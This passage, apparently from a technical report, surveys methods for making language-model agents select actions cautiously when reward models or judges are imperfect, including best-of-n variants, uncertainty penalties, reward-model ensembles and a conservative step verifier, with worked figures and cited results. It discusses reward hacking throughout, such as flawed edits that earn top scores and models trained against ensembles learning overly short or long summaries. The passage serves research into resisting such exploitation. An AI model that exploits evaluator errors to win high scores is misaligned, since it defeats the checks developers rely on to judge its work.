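| Corrected by shrinkage | 0.46 | 0.54 | Unfamiliar |
| Lower bound of one standard deviation | 0.35 | 0.30 | Familiar |

Shrinkage favours the unfamiliar edit because even an average edit is better than the familiar one. The lower bound doesn't use the average, and under it the unfamiliar edit would need a raw score above 0.85 to win, compared with 0.21 under shrinkage.

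If the prior is right, shrinkage leads to the better choice. The unfamiliar edit then has a 65% chance of being better and is better by 0.08 on average. No other rule based on these scores gives a higher expected quality. But the prior mean of 0.5 may come from routine edits. If unfamiliar edits average 0.4, the corrected score is 0.455 instead of 0.54, and the familiar edit scores slightly higher. Pessimism protects against not knowing which average applies, but like shrinkage, it doesn't protect against underestimating the error.

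An agent can also shrink the scores and then subtract the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty. This gives 0.37 for the familiar edit and 0.36 for the unfamiliar one.

Maximising expected quality can account for very harmful mistakes, so their severity alone doesn't justify pessimism, although it is a common argument for it. If an edit might delete the user's files, for example, a developer can count that harm in the edit's true quality. Pessimism is more useful when the developer can't say how likely such harm is. Xiao and colleagues mention a related defence from decision theory. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 that ranking options by their worst plausible value follows from certain axioms about people who dislike uncertainty, so their result justifies the rule only for someone who accepts those axioms.

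### Whether pessimism is the best rule

Jin and colleagues proved that their pessimistic algorithm is close to the best possible in the worst case for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Xiao and colleagues showed that other rules have the same property in a simpler setting, so there the property isn't a strong reason to be pessimistic.

They studied a single choice among $k$ actions, where a fixed dataset contains $n_i$ results for each action. The agent picks the action whose average result plus $\alpha/\sqrt{n_i}$ is highest. A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy (it picks by the average alone), and a positive $\alpha$ makes it optimistic. For a wide range of $\alpha$ on both sides of zero, the worst-case regret is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest that any rule can achieve. The least-tested action determines the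 worst case. It could be the best action or a bad one, and any fixed way of treating it will be wrong in one of these cases, as in the table of ten edits. This notion of optimality is coarse, so one rule can lose two or three times as much as another and still count as equally good.

The rules need different data to do well:

- **Pessimistic:** the data must measure at least one good action well.
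- **Optimistic:** the data must measure well every action that is worse than some good one.
- **Greedy:** the data must measure well both a good action and everything worse.

In simulations with 100 actions, pessimism did best when the data contained many results for the best or tenth-best action and few for the rest. Optimism did best when the data contained few results for the good actions and many for the others.

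Xiao and colleagues find a reason to favour pessimism when there are many actions. If five of ten actions, chosen at random, are well measured, the upper bound on regret is lower for pessimism than for optimism in at least 99.6% of cases, because optimism has the advantage only if those five are exactly the worst ones. In their simulations of actual regret, pessimism did better than optimism half the time with two actions, and that share grew as the number of actions rose.

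They also proved that no rule can be near-optimal in every individual case, since a rule that does very well in one can do arbitrarily worse than the best rule in another. Pessimism does perform best if one divides each rule's regret by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. But this standard discounts large losses when the best action is poorly measured, which is where pessimism tends to fail.

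Whether pessimism helps therefore depends on where the evaluator's data come from. If they come from a competent agent, they probably include at least one good action for most situations, and pessimism should work well. But if the usual repairs have already failed to fix a bug, the well-measured actions may all be bad, in which case a pessimistic agent would keep choosing among them and never find the repair that works.

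### Optimism when the agent can learn from mistakes

All these arguments assume that the agent can't collect new data. If it can, trying overrated actions tends to correct their estimates, as happens with a critic that keeps gathering experience. But underrated actions tend to stay underrated, because the agent gets no new evidence about actions it never tries.

Suppose a familiar tool solves 65% of tasks of a certain kind, and a new tool is equally likely to solve 90% or 30%. The new tool's expected success rate is 60%, so the familiar tool is the better choice for a single task. For 100 such tasks, the agent could use the new tool on the first ten and keep it if it solves at least seven. On average, the agent would solve half a task fewer during the trial but about 75 tasks in total, compared with 65 for a pessimistic agent, which would never try the new tool.

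The standard optimistic rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each score, and Jin and colleagues note that their penalty is the same bonus with its sign reversed. In *OLIVIA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent uses such a bonus to choose tools. A small scoring layer on top of the unchanged model predicts each tool's reward and receives feedback after every step on whether the task required the chosen tool. The bonus shrinks as the agent uses a tool more often in similar situations.

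Yu and colleagues tested OLIVIA with two small models on four sets of tool-use tasks. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of chosen tools that were right with the share of required tools that were chosen. With Qwen3-4B, F1 rose from 0.520 without learning to 0.585 with it on ToolBench, and from 0.272 to 0.366 on BFCL. Most of the gain may come from learning in general rather than from optimism, since a method that learns by keeping written notes also improved on the fixed agent in most tests and slightly outperformed OLIVIA in one. A moderate bonus worked best, because the agent was slow to correct early mistakes with a small one and wasted steps on poor tools with a large one. The feedback came from reference solutions, which are rarely available to an agent in real use.

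Optimism is also suitable only where mistakes do little harm. A coding agent can try an unfamiliar command in a disposable container, but the same command on a user's computer may do damage that later learning can't repair. A developer could let the agent be optimistic in the container, add the results to the evaluator's training data, and use pessimism on the user's computer. Pessimism would then rule out fewer good actions, because the evaluator's training data would cover more of them.

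## Pessimistic selection for language models

A language model seldom writes exactly the same patch twice, so an agent can't base a pessimistic penalty on how often an action occurs in the data. Developers can instead limit how far selection departs from the base model, measure how unusual each text is, compare the scores of several reward models, or rely less on the highest score.

### Limiting how often any response can win

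Best-of-n can make a response up to $n$ times as likely as it is under the base model, which is how rare flaws take over large pools. InferenceTimePessimism, an algorithm by Huang and colleagues, puts a limit on this increase that doesn't grow with the pool. It aims to return each response $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\cdot\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

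where $s(y)$ is the score, $\beta$ sets the strength of the pessimism, and $\lambda$ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. These probabilities maximise the average score minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence from the base model. Apart from a factor of two, this is the same distance $D$ that conservative Q-learning penalises. The algorithm works in three steps:

1. It draws $N$ responses from the base model and scores them.
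2. It finds the cutoff $\lambda$ at which $\max(0, (s-\lambda)/\beta)$ averages 1 over those responses.
3. It goes through a second set of $N$ responses and accepts each one with probability $(s-\lambda)/(s_{\max}-\lambda)$, or zero if the score is below the cutoff. Here $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. It returns the first response it accepts, or one extra, unchecked response if it accepts none.

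The five edits in the first table have scores of 0.50, 0.70, 0.65, 0.30 and 0.25. If the base model proposes each equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the cutoff is 0.45, and the agent takes edit 2 half the time, edit 3 40% of the time and edit 1 10% of the time. The average true quality is 0.52, compared with 0.40 for always taking the overrated edit 2. If $\beta$ is 0.01 or less, the agent always takes edit 2.

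The benefit is larger when a flaw is rare. In an earlier example, 1% of proposed edits had a flaw that earned the top score, and half of the others worked. Suppose flawed edits score 1, working edits 0.8 and broken edits 0. With $\beta = 0.2$, the agent takes a flawed edit 3% of the time and succeeds 97% of the time, however large the pool is. Best-of-n succeeded 93% of the time with six candidates and 1% of the time with 500. But $\beta$ has to suit the problem. With $\beta = 0.01$, the agent would take a flawed edit 22% of the time.

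Although the algorithm is pessimistic, it doesn't estimate how uncertain any particular score is. Two responses with the same score become more likely by the same factor, even if one is routine and the other bizarre. The algorithm therefore does little to protect against a flaw that is already common, such as the edits that catch an exception and return nothing.

Huang and colleagues prove that the algorithm's worst-case regret shrinks at the best possible rate as the evaluator improves, a rate that best-of-n can't always match. Adding samples may worsen the result, but can't push it below the guaranteed level. With the chi-squared distance, the algorithm needs roughly $s_{\max}/\beta$ samples, whereas with a KL penalty it could need about $e^{s_{\max}/\beta}$. For $s_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is 10 against 22,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

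In the experiments with Phi-3-Mini described earlier, InferenceTimePessimism helped most where the reward model was weak. With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on school maths by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With LLAMA-RM, the two methods were within one percentage point of each other on all three sets of questions. Most of the other differences favoured InferenceTimePessimism but were within the margins of error.

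This comparison used the best $\beta$ for InferenceTimePessimism but fixed best-of-n at 8,192 candidates. According to Sriraman and Block, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ mostly did better in practice, giving either better results or the same results with fewer samples.

Sriraman and Block's variant, $\mathcal{E}_M$-regularised best-of-n, is much simpler. It draws $N$ responses, ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top $N/M$, rounded up. With $N = 500$ and $M = 10$, it picks from the top 50. Selection makes no response more than about $M$ times as likely, so when $M = 10$, a flaw in 1% of proposals affects at most about 10% of choices. The name comes from a distance that counts only responses whose probability has increased by more than a factor of $M$. Sriraman and Block prove that the variant roughly matches well-tuned best-of-n on win-rate and doesn't get worse as $N$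 grows. They also show that InferenceTimePessimism can do far worse on win-rate.

The random choice lowers the true gain when the evaluator's errors are well behaved. In the Gaussian model with $\tau = \sigma = 1$, taking the best of five candidates gives a true gain of 0.82, while picking at random from the top two gives 0.59. Agents that consider only a few proposals per step would incur this loss at every step. Since $M$ needs tuning just as $n$ does, Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice unless a developer needs results that don't decline with $N$.

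### Penalising unfamiliar text

Caution, the method of Yu and colleagues, gives each response its own penalty based on a trained predictor's error. It reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations that such a predictor gets wrong.

Yu and colleagues took the hidden state $T(y)$, the long list of numbers described earlier, from one layer of a reward model and trained a small network $P$ to predict it from the text. For training, they used responses that the base model had written to practice questions from GSM8K, the school-level maths set, without marking any of them right or wrong. The network learns to predict the hidden states of typical responses and does worse on unusual ones. The agent then picks the response with the highest value of

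$$s(y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(y) - T(y)\rVert^2.$$

The researchers tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model, using up to 512 candidates. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K responses but also applied it to MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the accuracy at the best number of candidates and at 512:

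| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline in accuracy and raised the peak. The penalty weight didn't need to be exact. On a scale from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (penalty alone), weights of 0.6 and 0.8 gave 80.2% and 81.0% accuracy at 512 candidates, but a weight of 0.2 gave only 72.5%.

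On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model made selection worse. An uninformative score would give the same accuracy for any number of candidates, so the fall to 1.7% means that the highest scores went disproportionately to wrong answers. Adding this score to the penalty halved the accuracy, from 22.1% to 11.0%. A pessimistic rule works only if the penalty is large enough to cover the evaluator's mistakes, and here many wrong answers evidently had high scores and small penalties. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model relied on surface features that only resembled quality when tasks were much harder than its training data.

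The result also suggests that the penalty measures more than uncertainty. Knowing how uncertain each score is wouldn't by itself help an agent find correct answers, unless typical-looking answers are more often right. Format may partly explain the result. The prompt asked for the final answer after a special marker, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the incorrect laundry solution received a large penalty partly because it didn't follow this instruction. With the penalty, it fell from 1st to 996th out of 1,000, while the short, properly formatted answer to another problem rose from 976th to 1st. A simple format check might provide some of the same benefit.

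More accurate predictors made the method worse. With small predictors, whose errors on the hidden states were 0.24 to 0.28, the method reached 81.3% to 82.2% accuracy at the largest pool size. Full-size predictors cut the error to 0.13, but the method's accuracy was only 78.4% to 80.2%, because they also predicted the hidden states of unusual responses well. When the researchers trained the predictor to match the output of a random network instead of the reward model's hidden states, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%.

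Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified linear model. The proof assumes that the reward model is exactly right about the features that matter and wrong only about others. A judge that overrates long explanations breaks this assumption, and caution would penalize those explanations only slightly because they are common. The method could also reject the unusual repair that a hard bug needs, because the predictor's error shows that a text is unusual but not whether its score is too high or too low.

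### Disagreement between reward models

If several reward models give an action very different scores, at least some of them must be wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. Invented scores for two edits show how the rules differ:

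| | Familiar edit | Unfamiliar edit |
|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 0.60, 0.62, 0.63, 0.64, 0.66 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Lowest score | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The unfamiliar edit scores higher under the mean, but the familiar one scores higher under both pessimistic rules. Coste and colleagues tested the rules with the same design as Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Their gold standard was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, and the proxies in the main tests had 44 million. In some tests they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

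With up to 12,500 candidates, neither pessimistic rule showed any overoptimisation. Taking the mean did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, because a few members that score a response far too high can still raise its average. All three rules beat single reward models, with final gold scores up to about 30% higher with clean labels and 75% higher with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where the scale's zero is set, since a preference score has no natural zero.

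The lack of a fixed zero can also make the pessimistic rules unreliable. If one model scores every action for a prompt 3 points lower than the other models do, its score will always be the lowest, and the ensemble will rank actions exactly as that model does. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this by adding a small term to the training objective that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

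Their main experiment tested whether the members of an ensemble make different mistakes. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each with five more seeds to produce 25 reward models. These had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. When one of them chose the best of several responses, reward models built from a different language model scored its choices much lower than those built from the same one. Two reward models built from different language models picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

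Fine-tuned copies of one model therefore share errors from its original training, and each overrates the responses that the others rate highest. Ensembles built on different base models worked better but still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against such ensembles, the models learned to write overly short summaries if the ensemble scored factual accuracy and overly long ones if it scored summary quality. These failures came from training, which exploits errors more strongly than best-of-n does. Coste and colleagues used only fine-tuned copies of one base model, and their gold standard was another reward model, so their result may overstate how well an ensemble protects against mistakes that people would notice.

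Shared errors reduce the penalty from using an ensemble's lowest score instead of its mean. Suppose five members have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and any two members' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. Their scores differ only because of the unshared part of the errors, which has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The lowest score is on average $1.16 \times 0.5\sqrt{1-\rho}$ below the mean, which is 0.58 if $\rho = 0$ but only 0.29 if $\rho = 0.75$. If all five members overrate an edit by the same amount, their scores are identical and the penalty is zero.

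Scoring each candidate with five separate models also takes five times as much computing as using one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by giving one reward model three separate output layers, and reports less overoptimisation when training a language model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes two other ways to reduce computing, adding small modules to a shared model and averaging the parameters of several models. With all of these methods, the scores probably share even more errors than those from separate fine-tuned copies, because most of the network is the same.

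### Making the choice less sharp

Soft best-of-n draws $n$ candidates and picks candidate $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. For the five edits with $\lambda = 10$, the agent would take edit 2 in 56% of cases and edit 3 in 34%, for an average quality of 0.49. Like InferenceTimePessimism, this rule uses only the scores and doesn't account for how reliable each one is.

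Khalaf and colleagues provide a way to set $\lambda$, called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of responses with both the evaluator's scores and true qualities, and it replaces each score by its rank $u$, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Within a pool, differentiating the winner's expected quality with respect to $\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[q] = \mathbb{E}[q\,u] - \mathbb{E}[q]\,\mathbb{E}[u] = \operatorname{Cov}(q, u),$$

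where the averages use the current selection probabilities. A sharper choice helps as long as higher-ranked responses still tend to be better among those the agent is likely to pick. HedgeTune looks for the $\lambda$ at which this covariance averages zero over many pools. It can also tune $n$ for ordinary best-of-n.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relation between score and quality for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with the best $\lambda$ gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. With small trained reward models, soft best-of-n reached the peak true reward of ordinary best-of-n and stayed there as the number of candidates grew. When a reward model's ranking was harmful throughout, the best $\lambda$ was zero, which means ignoring the reward model.

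HedgeTune needs true quality scores, which Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting from a stronger reward model or an LLM judge that takes too much compute to run on every candidate. HedgeTune would then treat that model's errors as true quality. It also uses one $\lambda$ for every task, though the evaluator may rank edits well for easy bugs and badly for hard ones. Li found that judges make different mistakes with each version of an agent, so a developer would need to repeat the calibration after updating the agent.

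### Conservative Q-learning for a step verifier

The methods described so far either leave the reward model's training unchanged or train several copies. *VerifierQ* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2024) builds pessimism into the training of a verifier that scores each step of a maths solution. At the end of each step, the verifier predicts "+" or "−", and the probability it assigns to "+" serves as a Q-value.

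Ordinary Q-learning needs the highest score among all possible next steps, but nobody can list every sentence a model might write. VerifierQ estimates that maximum from the steps in the data, as implicit Q-learning does. It also includes a term from conservative Q-learning that lowers scores the data don't support. To keep the scores between 0 and 1, it halves the usual label:

$$y = \tfrac12\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h', a')\big),$$

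where $r$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. The halving itself limits how far overestimates can build up. If each maximum is too high by $b$, the excess in the labels approaches $0.495b/0.505$, or about $0.98b$ with $\gamma = 0.99$, however long the solution is. In the earlier chain of three situations, the excess kept growing with every step. The price is a short horizon, since whether the step three places ahead is correct changes the label by only about 0.06.

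Qi and colleagues tested VerifierQ, a 1.1-billion-parameter verifier that chose among up to 256 solutions, judging each by its lowest-scoring step. On both GSM8K and MATH, it was more accurate than a verifier trained with ordinary supervised learning. On GSM8K, it also beat versions of Q-learning without the conservative term, so that term probably contributed to the gain. When they replaced important words in correct solutions with wrong ones, the ordinary verifier generally gave the wrong words higher scores than VerifierQ did.

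However, every verifier did worse on MATH than a simple majority vote among the solutions. One round of training took about 10 hours for VerifierQ, compared with 4 for the ordinary verifier, and results were sensitive to the settings. For the main results, Qi and colleagues tested five values of one setting on each dataset and reported the best, which may have inflated VerifierQ's lead.

### A test on robot actions

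There appear to be few published tests of these corrections with strong current judges or on the actions of language-model agents. The closest recent evidence comes from robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model proposed up to 75 short arm movements at each decision, and a simulator predicted the result of each one and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added three kinds of error to the simulator: noise of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responded too strongly, and one that responded too weakly.

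Across 60 tasks, the robot completed 43.8% safely without selection. Choosing among 75 movements raised this to 47.0% on average with the faulty simulators and 49.8% with an accurate one, so selection helped overall despite the errors. It hurt performance in some cases, which Khattar and colleagues chose to illustrate the problem. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda and positions were noisy, success fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75.

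At 75 candidates, soft best-of-n did somewhat better than taking the highest score:

| Planted error | Safe completion, highest score | Safe completion, soft choice |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and for each error the table shows the result at a favourable selection strength, picked from four after the test. The two best results are slightly above the 49.8% that the robot achieved by taking the highest score from an accurate simulator. If that difference is real, the soft choice does more than protect against the planted errors, perhaps because it also helps with a weakness of the accurate simulator, which looks only five control steps ahead.

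Filtering out actions predicted to be unsafe became less reliable as the number of candidates grew. In one analysis, Khattar and colleagues kept only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe and picked the one with the most progress. On the same recorded decisions, this rule chose an unsafe movement 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. A larger pool contains more movements wrongly predicted to be both safe and effective, and a filter that relies on the same predictions can't remove them. Reweighting the scores for safety and progress slightly improved results when the arm responded too strongly, but reduced safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% when it responded too weakly.

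### What each method costs and requires

The methods differ less in computing cost than in what a developer has to know or have access to:

| Method | Extra work per choice | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| InferenceTimePessimism | Up to twice the samples | The range of scores and a good $\beta$ |
| $\mathcal{E}_M$-regularised best-of-n | None | A good $M$ |
| Caution | Roughly one more scoring pass per candidate | Typical responses, the reward model's hidden states and a good $\lambda$ |
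| Ensemble of five | Four more scoring passes per candidate | Five reward models with different errors and a common scale |
| Soft best-of-n with HedgeTune | None | Responses with known true quality |
| VerifierQ | None | Labels for individual steps and about 2.5 times the training time |

Caution can't work with a judge available only through an online service, because such services don't normally reveal hidden states. An ensemble can use these judges, and a developer could combine judges from several companies, although judges from different model families may still share errors.

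All these methods except the lowest-score rule need a setting for how pessimistic to be, and the right setting depends on how unreliable the evaluator is. A developer can find it by trying several settings on tasks with known results, but separating success rates of 75% and 80% by two standard errors would take about 560 tasks per setting, or fewer if all settings are tested on the same tasks. The best setting's score on those tasks would also be too high, because the setting was chosen for having the highest score.

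One could use the same tasks to find the best $n$ for ordinary best-of-n, so best-of-n with that $n$ is a fairer baseline than best-of-n with hundreds of candidates. On GSM8K, caution beats the reward model alone by 9.6 percentage points when both choose among 512 candidates, but by 3.3 points when each uses its own best number of candidates.
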